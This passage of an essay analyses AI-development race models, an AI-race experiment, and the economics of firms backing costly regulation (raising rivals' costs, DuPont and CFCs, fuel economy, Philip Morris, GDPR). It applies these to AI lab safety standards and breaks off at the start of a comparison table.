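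The two models disagree because racers in the older one choose only once and never learn. In that model, the most capable team is certain to win if it cuts safety enough, so waiting is useless and the laggard can only threaten. In Stafford and colleagues' model, racers can wait for safer technology and a laggard can win by luck, so a state that is level with its rival has a reason to wait.

The better model for AI depends on how bad losing would be and whether a weaker system could still win. Between hostile states, losing could plausibly be very bad, and a weaker system could plausibly still win. A company that loses to another company usually survives, particularly if it earns most of its money elsewhere, as Meta does. Among companies, leaders cutting corners because a rival is close therefore seem a greater danger than a desperate laggard.

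Safer technology can also lead a laggard to take more risk. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions of the technology whenever the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Just above that level, the laggard can hold back. A discovery that lowered the risk from slightly above 17% to slightly below it would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, even though each attempt would be safer.

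### Laggards that give up and leaders that rush

Older research on patent races predicts that laggards will reduce their effort. In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled races in which firms watch and respond to each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh note that one theme of that work is the discouragement of laggards. A firm with little chance of winning the patent has little reason to keep paying for research, so it falls further behind or drops out. In the extreme case, even a slight lead makes the rival quit immediately.

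*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) connects this work with the theory that laggards gamble. In its model, racers can make a risky move, so a follower that isn't far behind stays in the race because the move might let it catch up. As the move's outcome becomes less variable, the model returns to the earlier result, in which a slight lead ends the race. Whether a laggard keeps racing can therefore depend on whether it has a risky option.

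Laggards also become discouraged in experiments. Kassab and Xie (2025) ran a laboratory patent race in which players invested most in research when they were tied, less when ahead and least when behind. But how much to invest and how much risk to take are separate choices. A laggard could cut its research budget and spend what remains on a long shot, which would fit both this experiment and Cabral's theory.

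Leaders also have reasons to rush. Cabral explains that in many older models, a leader gains more by extending its lead than a laggard loses by falling further back, so the leader works harder. Stafford and colleagues add that if the laggard is about to deploy something dangerous, the leader may deploy its own technology early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A leader that sincerely worries about safety could therefore still speed up.

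### An experiment with 338 players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

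Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the game. Its probability rose in proportion to the share of their moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Losers faced no setback, so a player who was sure to lose could play unsafe without that risk.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. The researchers expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time. A player's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time.

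The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When both players had just played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe move, after adjusting for the player's first move (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the odds were about 21% lower per step, and the difference could more easily be due to chance (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113).

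The pattern disappeared when a player's own last move was unsafe, and a bigger lead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler analysis that estimated one average effect of position also found this association, but the estimate was only marginally significant. The title is therefore too strong, because falling behind was associated with more unsafe play only in some situations.

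The rival's last move predicted unsafe play better than the score did. For a player who had just played safe, the odds of switching to an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This link appeared in every version of the analysis that included the rival's last move. It suggests that players were responding to each other more than to the score.

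Winners also played unsafe more often than losers, but this doesn't contradict the idea that laggards are more reckless, because the rules guarantee it. Both players make the same number of moves, so whoever makes more unsafe ones finishes in front. For the same reason, a player who is one step ahead has made exactly two more unsafe moves than the rival. Leaders in this game have already taken more risks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put them there. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random would be a better test.

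### Taking risks and opposing a rule

A racer that takes risks may still want a rule that stops everyone from taking them. In the experiment, two players who always play safe can each expect to earn 59 units over an average game of nine rounds. If both always play unsafe and the maximum risk is 60%, each can expect only about 27. A rule that made both play safe would more than double their expected earnings, even though either player would fall behind by playing safe alone. At a maximum risk of 10%, the same rule would lower each player's expected earnings by about two units.

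An earlier paper, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), models a short AI race in which unsafe racers move faster but risk a setback. When unsafe racers are one and a half times as fast, racers would all do better if everyone played safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%. But unsafe play still spreads until the risk reaches 78%, because careful racers lose. A safety rule that binds everyone therefore makes racers better off when the risk is between 33% and 78%, but only holds them back when it is below 33%. The model produced the same ranges when racers shared the harm from a setback.

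Racers in that model start level, and a laggard's view of a rule could depend on when it takes effect. Suppose a player in the experiment is one step behind in the fourth round, when a rule forces both players to play safe from then on. The gap can no longer close, so the laggard is certain to lose the prize. The rule doesn't protect it from a setback either, because only winners and tied players can suffer setbacks. The same player could therefore welcome the rule in the first round but oppose it in the fourth.

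A real AI catastrophe would also hurt the losers of the race, which gives a laggard a reason for restraint that the players in the experiment lacked. The leader could also offer the laggard something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries, though whether the deal holds depends on the gap between leader and laggard. The same laggard might have raced without the deal, so its willingness to take risks is a poor guide to whether it would sign.

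## When a costly rule is good for a firm

A rule's effect on a firm's profit is a better guide to whether the firm will support it than the cost of obeying it. A rule can cost a firm money and still raise its profit if it costs the firm's competitors more. Economists worked this out in industries such as trucking, timber and electricity, where companies sometimes lobby for rules that make their own products more expensive.

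### Capture and raising rivals' costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the rules that govern them, and that those rules mainly benefit the industry. A government can help an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Subsidies are often the least attractive of these to the industry, because they draw in new firms that share the money, while barriers to entry keep new firms out. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

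People now call this regulatory capture, though Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. They also think he exaggerated, since businesses have often fought costly rules and lost. His evidence was also ambiguous. He found that American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railways carried goods over shorter distances and so competed more directly with trucks. This pattern fits capture, but it also fits concern for the public, since states with long rail journeys may have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger.

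A narrower idea is *raising rivals' costs*, or gaining from a rule that costs competitors more than it costs oneself. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) consider an industry with one dominant firm and many small competitors. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Suppose a product standard adds $10 per unit to the small firms' costs and $2 to the dominant firm's, and the price rises by $4. The dominant firm then earns $2 more per unit, even if it sells no more than before. Unlike a price war, this strategy requires no initial losses, and it works even if the competitors stay in business.

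Whether a rule raises rivals' costs depends on its effect on competitors, and whether it is a case of capture depends on its effect on the public, so either can happen without the other. A legal minimum price can hurt customers without holding back any firm in the industry. A rule that favours large firms can still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A drug company that profits from the approval rules has not captured the regulator if patients are better off too.

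### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule that serves both private profit and a public cause can attract an odd alliance. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) names this alliance after two groups that supported laws closing American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted their legal competitors closed for a day.

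The two groups want different provisions in a rule. Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but did not need a ban on drinking it. One of his later examples is the American timber company Weyerhaeuser, which restricted logging on 320,000 acres in the early 1990s to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl. Logging restrictions for the owl also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and timber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81% higher than a year earlier.

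The Baptists may still be right about alcohol, and the environmentalists about owls. One organization can also have both motives. An AI lab could employ researchers who fear a catastrophe and have investors who expect to profit from the rule those researchers want.

### How much better prepared a firm must be

Yandle's theory doesn't specify how large an advantage a firm needs to profit from a costly rule. Kennard (2020) calculates this in *The Enemy of My Enemy* for two firms that sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. A rule of strictness r adds r/F to a firm's cost per unit, where F is the firm's preparedness. Kennard was studying limits on carbon emissions, so preparedness includes modern machinery and access to clean power.

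If α is the strength of demand and q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs, the price is α − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is its output multiplied by its margin, the difference between the price and its cost per unit:

profit₁ = q₁ × (α − q₁ − q₂ − r/F₁)

For any given output by its rival, firm 1 earns the most by producing:

q₁ = (α − q₂ − r/F₁) / 2

The same equation holds for firm 2 with the labels swapped. Solving the two together gives:

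q₁ = (α + r × (1/F₂ − 2/F₁)) / 3

At this output, firm 1's margin is equal to q₁, so its profit is q₁ squared:

profit₁ = (α + r × (1/F₂ − 2/F₁))² / 9

A stricter rule, meaning a higher r, raises firm 1's profit only if 1/F₂ is greater than 2/F₁, that is, only if F₁ is more than twice F₂. The factor of two appears because an increase in a firm's own cost lowers its output twice as much as an equal increase in its rival's cost raises it.

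For example, let α be $30, r be 9 and the rival's preparedness be 1, with output in millions of units.

| Firm 1's preparedness | Firm 1's added cost per unit | Rival's added cost per unit | Firm 1's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1.5 times its rival's | $6 | $9 | $81 million | $36 million |
| 3 times its rival's | $3 | $9 | $121 million | $25 million |

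The firm with three times its rival's preparedness gains $21 million from the rule. The firm with 1.5 times its rival's preparedness loses $19 million, even though its market share rises from 50% to 60%. Taking customers from a rival is therefore not enough to make a rule profitable. Customers pay more in both cases, so the public gains only if the rule prevents enough harm to outweigh the higher prices. The profit formula does not include that harm.

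The formula also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to the firm itself. The firm that loses $19 million from the rule could still support it to reduce the risk of that harm.

A firm needs a smaller cost advantage to gain from the rule when it has more competitors. According to the appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy*, a firm in a market of three gains if its added cost is below two-thirds of its rivals' average, and a firm in a market of ten gains if it is below nine-tenths. A firm needs a larger advantage if it also faces foreign competitors that the rule doesn't cover. With three domestic firms and one foreign one, a domestic firm gains only if its added cost is less than half its domestic rivals' average. The appendix also shows that even the less prepared of two established firms may support a stricter rule if it keeps newcomers out.

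The economic model concerns costs that rise with each unit sold, so applying it to AI requires some care. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most theory on raising rivals' costs also focuses on these costs. A safety audit is closer to a fixed cost, since it costs about the same however many people use the AI model. If the rule in the example cost each firm a flat $30 million, neither would change its output and each would earn $70 million. A firm would gain only if the cost drove its rival out, leaving it with the whole market and a profit of $195 million after paying it.

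A leading lab has a commercial reason to want a fixed-cost safety standard only if it expects the standard to drive laggards out, slow their research or keep newcomers away. The standard costs the leader a smaller share of its revenue than it costs laggards, but that difference alone doesn't raise the leader's profit.

### Evidence from a climate bill

Kennard tested the theory on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate. Companies in the same industry took opposite sides. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter ran on electricity generated almost entirely from coal, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico.

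To test whether this pattern was general, Kennard collected data on 8,216 listed American firms in 276 industries. A firm counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard estimated the cost to each firm's competitors from the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity and, separately, from the share in areas with coal reserves. Missing data reduced the first analysis to 531 firms and the second to about 2,700.

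Both analyses used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and adjusted for characteristics such as the firm's own location and market share. A firm was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill if its competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation above average. Few firms lobbied for it, so this is a rise in probability from about 0.8% to 1.4%.

Neither the firm's own exposure to coal nor its market share clearly predicted support. In the larger analysis, the coefficient was 3.47 for competitors' costs (standard error 1.20), 0.21 for the firm's own costs (standard error 0.41), and 0.35 for market share (standard error 1.72). The market share estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

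Investors also seem to have expected some firms to gain. After the House vote, manufacturers' share prices did worse on average than the wider market's movements would have suggested, but in many industries a minority of firms did better than that.

Kennard describes the estimates as purely correlational. They rely on where firms have their headquarters, but about 15% of a sample of 100 firms had no production there. The study covers one bill and doesn't test whether the required advantage is a factor of two. It also doesn't measure what managers believed about climate change, so it can't show whether the supporters were sincere.

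### Inventing a way to a stricter standard

A firm can also create the advantage that makes a strict rule profitable. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that announces a standard, waits for firms to develop cheaper ways of meeting it, and then revises it. Successful research encourages the regulator to tighten the standard. A firm therefore has a reason to do more research to raise its competitors' costs, although a tighter standard would also raise its own costs, which discourages research.

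A monopolist has no competitors to hurt with a stricter standard. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist does no research if the regulator is free to revise the standard, and the regulator requires a 77% cut in pollution per unit. If two firms compete, both do research and the regulator requires a 97% cut. If one firm held back, its rival's research could lead to a standard that only the rival could meet cheaply.

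When compliance costs one firm roughly two and a half to three times as much as the other, the firm with lower costs does much more research, and the resulting standard drives its rival out of the market. In this example, consumers still gain and pollution falls, so raising a rival's costs can serve the public even when it forces the rival out. If the gap in compliance costs is larger still, the regulator prefers not to regulate.

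Firms have less incentive to research compliance technology when rivals can copy it. In Puller's model, neither firm does any research if 80% of each firm's technology leaks to the other. The same logic suggests that an AI lab that publishes its safety methods gives up part of the advantage it could gain from a strict safety standard. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the assumed costs and demand, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to other industries.

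Puller's real examples include DuPont, the American car makers and Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. In 1991 the oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator research showing that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. It had already applied for a patent on such petrol but didn't tell the regulator.

The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's patent, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents per gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The research may well have helped reduce pollution, but it also let Unocal charge its competitors for complying with the standard.

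### Readiness for a particular rule

These models suggest that a firm's commercial interest in a rule depends on how ready it is for that rule compared with its competitors. Being the largest firm or having the best technology may help, but neither guarantees an advantage. Kennard describes how Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. The company then found that the standard was much harder on competitors with older gas plants. It gained market share and joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard in 2007. Xcel was already the largest provider when it opposed the first standard, so its size can't explain why it changed its position.

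An AI firm would be better prepared for a safety standard if it already had good security, working safeguards and staff who can test for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai would be poorly prepared for a standard that required models to refuse dangerous requests, since its GLM-5.2 model refused none in SaferAI's tests. A laggard that had invested in safeguards could be better prepared for the same standard than a leader that hadn't.

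A lab's readiness also varies by rule. Excellent safeguards give a lab no special advantage under a ceiling on capability, and a lab with poor safeguards may lose nothing as long as its models are below the ceiling. A single ranking of labs therefore can't predict support for both safeguard requirements and capability ceilings.

In Kennard's model, when the less prepared firm becomes better prepared, the rule costs the industry less, but the other firm also has less reason to lobby for it. The second effect is sometimes stronger, and the government then adopts a weaker rule. Helping laggards comply with an AI rule could therefore reduce their opposition to it but also weaken support among leaders.

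### Accepting a mild rule to avoid a harsher one

Firms sometimes back a rule that would leave them worse off than no rule, because they expect a stricter one otherwise. The firm in the earlier example, with 1.5 times its rival's preparedness, earns $100 million without a rule and $81 million under the strict rule. If it expects the strict rule, it may back one that is one-third as strict, which would leave it with about $93 million.

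If the firm expects no regulation otherwise, it should oppose the mild rule, at least on commercial grounds. But if the mild rule would prevent the strict one, the firm should support it when the strict rule would otherwise have more than about a 35% chance of being adopted. The two cases differ only in the firm's forecast, not in its costs or its opinion of regulation.

A firm may also prefer one uniform rule to a patchwork of local ones. If ten states each required an audit costing $5 million, a firm that operated in all ten should prefer a single national audit if it cost less than $50 million. A firm that operated in only one state would prefer the state audit if the national one cost more than $5 million.

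Yandle gives a similar explanation of why industry supported federal environmental law in the United States. Before that law, polluters faced lawsuits in front of somewhat unpredictable judges who could shut them down. Federal standards were more uniform and also made it harder for new competitors to enter. A related tactic is to reduce pollution voluntarily to head off government action. Puller cites research by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett that found evidence consistent with this tactic in data on toxic chemical releases.

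Kennard argues that some multinational companies gain from differences between countries' climate rules. A company that buys its parts abroad avoids the cost that a domestic carbon rule adds to the parts its competitors buy at home. The wish for compatible policies across countries, a common explanation for why multinationals support climate regulation, may therefore explain less than people think.

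Firms may become more supportive of regulation as it becomes more likely, whether they want to hurt rivals or avoid a harsher rule. In Kennard's model, when the policymaker has little interest in regulating, a firm that would profit from a rule spends almost nothing on promoting it, while its opponent keeps spending. Likewise, a firm has no reason to back a mild rule to avoid a harsher one until the harsher one is a real threat.

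Firms that support a rule for different reasons can be expected to disagree about how strict it should be. A firm with more than twice its rival's preparedness gains from every increase in strictness, while a firm trying to avoid a harsher rule wants the mildest one that will prevent it.

The condition for backing a rule still works in these cases if the firm compares both profit and risk with what it expects to happen otherwise. A mild AI rule might make a catastrophe less likely than no rule would, but more likely than a stricter rule would. A lab that sincerely feared catastrophe and expected the stricter rule to pass if the mild one failed would have a reason to oppose the mild one, even though its opposition might look like hostility to regulation.

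## Who backed the rules in other industries

The models of costly rules suggest that a firm's readiness for a rule matters more than its size in whether it supports the rule. This can be tested in several industries where rival firms took opposite sides on the same rule. The best-known example is DuPont, an American chemical company that fought limits on its own product for more than a decade and then called for a worldwide phase-out.

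### How DuPont changed sides

DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics cleaning. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts its share in the mid-1970s at more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

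DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked Congress to wait two or three years and warned that CFCs were worth $8 billion a year to the American economy. The United States banned most CFC spray cans by 1978 anyway. The main European producing countries did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses in 1980, DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to oppose the proposal.

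The pressure then eased. New scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss from at least 10% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found that it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September, DuPont announced its support for an international limit on production. It then supported the Montreal Protocol, a September 1987 treaty that required countries to halve production over roughly a decade, but it opposed a complete phase-out.

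On 15 March 1988, a NASA panel reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, says that DuPont opposed regulation until March 1988, but more detailed histories show that it began supporting a limit 18 months earlier. Any explanation therefore has to cover both its acceptance of a limit in 1986 and its acceptance of a ban in 1988.

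European producers were slower to support limits. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The European industry as a whole reluctantly accepted a limit, but only one that left room for its output to grow. It suspected that DuPont had changed its mind because of a secret breakthrough in substitutes.

### The case that DuPont acted for profit

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to earn more if substitutes replaced CFCs. The loss of the spray-can market had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. They were also harder to make, so fewer companies could compete.

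Customers would not pay more for substitutes while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on a worldwide rule. Grey quotes a DuPont director, Joseph Glass, who said that with most of a $3 billion market about to disappear, "there is tremendous market potential".

Grey's model shows how such a rule can divide an industry. Two identical firms each decide whether to invest in a clean technology, and the government then sets a pollution tax that the firms can influence by lobbying. In the simplest version, customers buy the same total amount whatever the price.

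Suppose each firm earns $100 million without a tax. If one firm invests and the tax raises its market share from 50% to 60%, Grey's equations imply that its profit rises to $144 million before the cost of the investment, while its rival's falls to $64 million. If the rival also invests, each firm again earns $100 million before that cost.

The investment is therefore worth $44 million to the firm that moves first but only $36 million to the other. If it costs $40 million, only one firm will invest. That firm will lobby for the tax and its rival will lobby against it, though they started out equal. Without the tax the investment would earn nothing, so a firm that can't influence the government may never invest. In Grey's model, lobbying that leads a firm to switch to clean technology always leaves society better off.

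DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable CFCs that DuPont still sold, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute. But these setbacks came after 1988, so they are weak evidence of what DuPont expected when it changed sides.

### The roles of science and the threat of US law

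The profit motive alone does not easily explain the timing. By the late 1970s, CFC margins were already poor and DuPont had identified possible substitutes, yet it fought the EPA's plan in 1980. By 1986, the ozone hole had changed the science and the politics. Joe Steed, one of the two DuPont scientists, and the head of the industry alliance both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

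An American law would have helped European producers, who had already gained from a restriction on spray cans that did not bind them. A treaty would bind both sides, and by supporting one, DuPont was in effect accepting a milder rule to avoid the ten-year phase-out that the EPA wanted. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

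DuPont's managers credited science for the 1988 decision to phase out CFCs. One told Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effects during the week the company made it. Falkner doubts that science was enough, because the NASA report was not conclusive and did not call for any particular policy. DuPont could have defended the existing treaty, as most companies that used CFCs did. It also considered its reputation. Its vice-president for external affairs argued that another producer would announce a phase-out if DuPont didn't do so first, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit.

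A later dispute reveals more about motive. Two families of chemicals could replace CFCs. HCFCs still damage ozone, though much less, while HFCs contain no chlorine and don't damage it. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and in 1990 it opposed strict limits on them. The British producer ICI had moved more decisively into HFCs and promoted an early switch to them. European governments, except France's, later pressed for an early phase-out of some HCFCs, while the United States resisted.

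The environmental aim had not changed, but the two sides had swapped positions, and each was now stricter about the chemicals its own industry relied on less. DuPont argued that without HCFCs, many customers would keep using CFCs for longer. The argument may well have been true, but it also suited DuPont's investments.

Science and the threat of American law best explain when DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. Profit best explains why it wanted a worldwide rule and which chemicals it tried to protect. Supporting limits was easier for DuPont than it would be for an AI lab that sells little besides its models, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1986.

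### How far substitutes existed before the treaty

If DuPont already had finished substitutes in 1986, its support for a limit would look like a plan to exploit them. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested that possibility by comparing the number of American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with the number on 28 industrial pollutants unrelated to ozone.

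Before the treaty, an average of 5.4 patents a year mentioned each substitute. From 1988 to 1992, the treaty was associated with about 21 more patents a year for each one, an increase of nearly 400%. A second method, which treated the 14 substitutes as one group and built a closer comparison for it, gave an increase of about 135%.

Europeans suspected that the firms had developed substitutes earlier and kept them secret, but this was probably wrong. Firms with secret substitutes would likely have rushed to patent them as soon as countries signed the treaty, before a competitor did. Instead, the number of patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Substitutes would also have been hard to keep secret, because producers had to test new chemicals with their customers.

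But chemists had known most of the substitute molecules for decades, and one, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. Companies still had to find cheap ways to make the others, test whether they were toxic and adapt equipment to them. DuPont and its American competitor Allied were the quickest to patent after the treaty was signed. Within weeks, both applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, which suggests they had a head start on some technologies.

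DuPont was only months ahead of ICI. It expected to begin commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, by the end of 1990. When DuPont supported a limit in 1986, it had no finished product and was acting on what it expected to be able to make.

Dugoua's estimate covers everything that happened to CFCs after 1987, including the NASA report and the stricter treaties of 1990 and 1992, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the 1987 treaty from that of the science that made further restrictions likely. Public pressure is unlikely to be the main cause, because patents also rose for substitutes that consumers never encounter. Either way, most of the inventive work came after the companies had accepted a limit, and restricting the old product sped up research on new ones.

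### Fuel economy and the smallest of three carmakers

In the American car industry, the largest company, General Motors (GM), opposed the fuel-economy standard. A 1975 law required each carmaker's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985. As the deadline approached, Time reported that only Chrysler, the smallest of the three big American carmakers, would meet the standard, while Ford would average 25.9 and GM 25.1.

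The penalty was $5 per car for every tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. GM therefore faced a fine of about $120 per car and Ford about $80, while Chrysler faced none. GM could have owed up to $400 million in total.

GM and Ford asked the government to relax its fuel economy standard. The regulator lowered the 1986 standard to 26.0 miles per gallon, the most it thought the two companies could achieve, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1988). It accepted that both had made reasonable plans to comply, but that falling petrol prices had drawn buyers back to larger cars. Consumer groups, several cities and the state of California challenged the decision in court and lost. GM later asked the regulator to cut the 1985 standard too, after that model year had ended, according to a court opinion on Justia.

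Chrysler sided with the environmentalists. The D.C. Circuit's record of the case lists it as a friend of the court urging the judges to send the lower standard back to the regulator. Puller writes that Chrysler favoured a standard higher than 27.5, but the court record and the Heritage Foundation's contemporary paper *Why Auto Mileage Rules Should Be Relaxed* show only that it defended the existing one.

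Chrysler's advantage came from the cars it sold more than from better technology. It had given up much of its large-car business in the early 1980s, so a strict standard cost it little and made large cars more expensive for its competitors to sell. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *DOT's Proposal to Reduce Fuel Economy Standards*, recounts that whenever GM and Ford warned of lost jobs, Chrysler replied that the two companies wanted weaker rules so they could keep building big, profitable cars.

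Forty years later, Chrysler's owner took the opposite side. In December 2025, the heads of Stellantis, which now owns Chrysler, and Ford both praised President Trump's plan to roll back fuel economy standards, according to the Safe Climate Campaign's *Trump backs rollback of fuel economy standards for auto industry* (2025). This suggests that a company may stop supporting a rule when its products change and the rule is no longer convenient. It does not prove that Chrysler's earlier support was insincere, because its owners, its products and the rule had all changed.

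### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In the tobacco industry, the largest company supported regulation. Philip Morris sold 50.4% of the cigarettes in the United States in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. In June 2009, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad authority over how companies make and market tobacco. A spokesman for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, told The Washington Times (2009) that the company had backed the bill. R.J. Reynolds, a major competitor, argued that the FDA was already overburdened.

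That August, several of Philip Morris's rivals challenged the law in court. The U.S. government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009) lists Reynolds, Lorillard and some smaller firms as plaintiffs, but not Philip Morris.

Limits on marketing suit the company that already has the most customers. A competitor's spokeswoman told CSP Daily News that such limits make it harder to persuade smokers to switch brands, and that in a shrinking market a company can grow only by taking customers from others. A Reynolds spokesman quoted in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* called the tobacco legislation the most anti-competitive in decades. The law worked a little like a freeze, since it made companies' market positions harder to change.

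Philip Morris was among the companies that sued to stop an earlier attempt by the FDA to regulate tobacco. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that power, but Philip Morris began to seek regulation that same year, according to *Thank You for Regulating* (2014). The company was therefore not just adapting to a rule that already bound it, though it may have feared something worse later.

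The company had also prepared for regulation. It had set up a worldwide regulatory affairs division in 1993, and a 1999 internal presentation recommended working with regulators on unresolved scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*. Other tobacco companies were also preparing, so preparation alone does not explain why the companies took different sides.

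Internal documents that emerged from litigation suggest that Philip Morris also wanted to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. An Altria lawyer said publicly that supporting the bill would strengthen the company's reputation as the most responsible cigarette maker. Glantz and colleagues, who criticised the law on public health grounds, warned that the industry could use its new status as "FDA regulated" to rehabilitate its products.

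A company may back a rule to improve its reputation, a motive distinct from holding back competitors and from sincere concern about harm. It can gain from looking responsible even if the rule doesn't burden its rivals. This motive could also apply to an AI lab that wants the trust of customers, governments or potential employees.

### The companies that sold the replacement for CFCs

HFCs, the chemicals that replaced many CFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The companies that later campaigned to restrict them included Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, and Honeywell, which merged with Allied in 1999. DuPont and Allied had been the quickest to patent the first generation of substitutes, and their successors now held patents on a newer, more expensive generation.

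The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Climate Rent-Seeking Backfiring on Chemours* describes the campaign as an attempt to profit from captive customers. The institute opposes most such regulation, and its article gets the full name of HFCs wrong, so its judgement of the companies' motives deserves some caution. Still, the companies had a clear commercial interest, because a limit on HFCs would push customers towards products that only a few companies could legally sell.

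The European Union restricted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), and countries agreed to limit global production in an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Illegal HFCs from China then undercut the new products in Europe, and Chemours partly blamed them for disappointing earnings. Chemours's profit from the restrictions therefore depended on enforcement. A leading AI lab would have the same problem with a mandatory slowdown that its foreign rivals could evade.

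### A privacy law that helped companies that had resisted it

A rule can help the largest firms even if they never wanted it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. Large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the draft.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018 but lasted longer in advertising.

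The rise in concentration does not by itself show that Google and Facebook wanted the law. Likewise, if an AI licensing rule left only three labs in business, that would show that the rule favoured them, but not that they had supported it for that reason, or at all.

### Size, technical lead and readiness compared

| Case | Largest firm | Firm best prepared for the rule |
|---|---|---|
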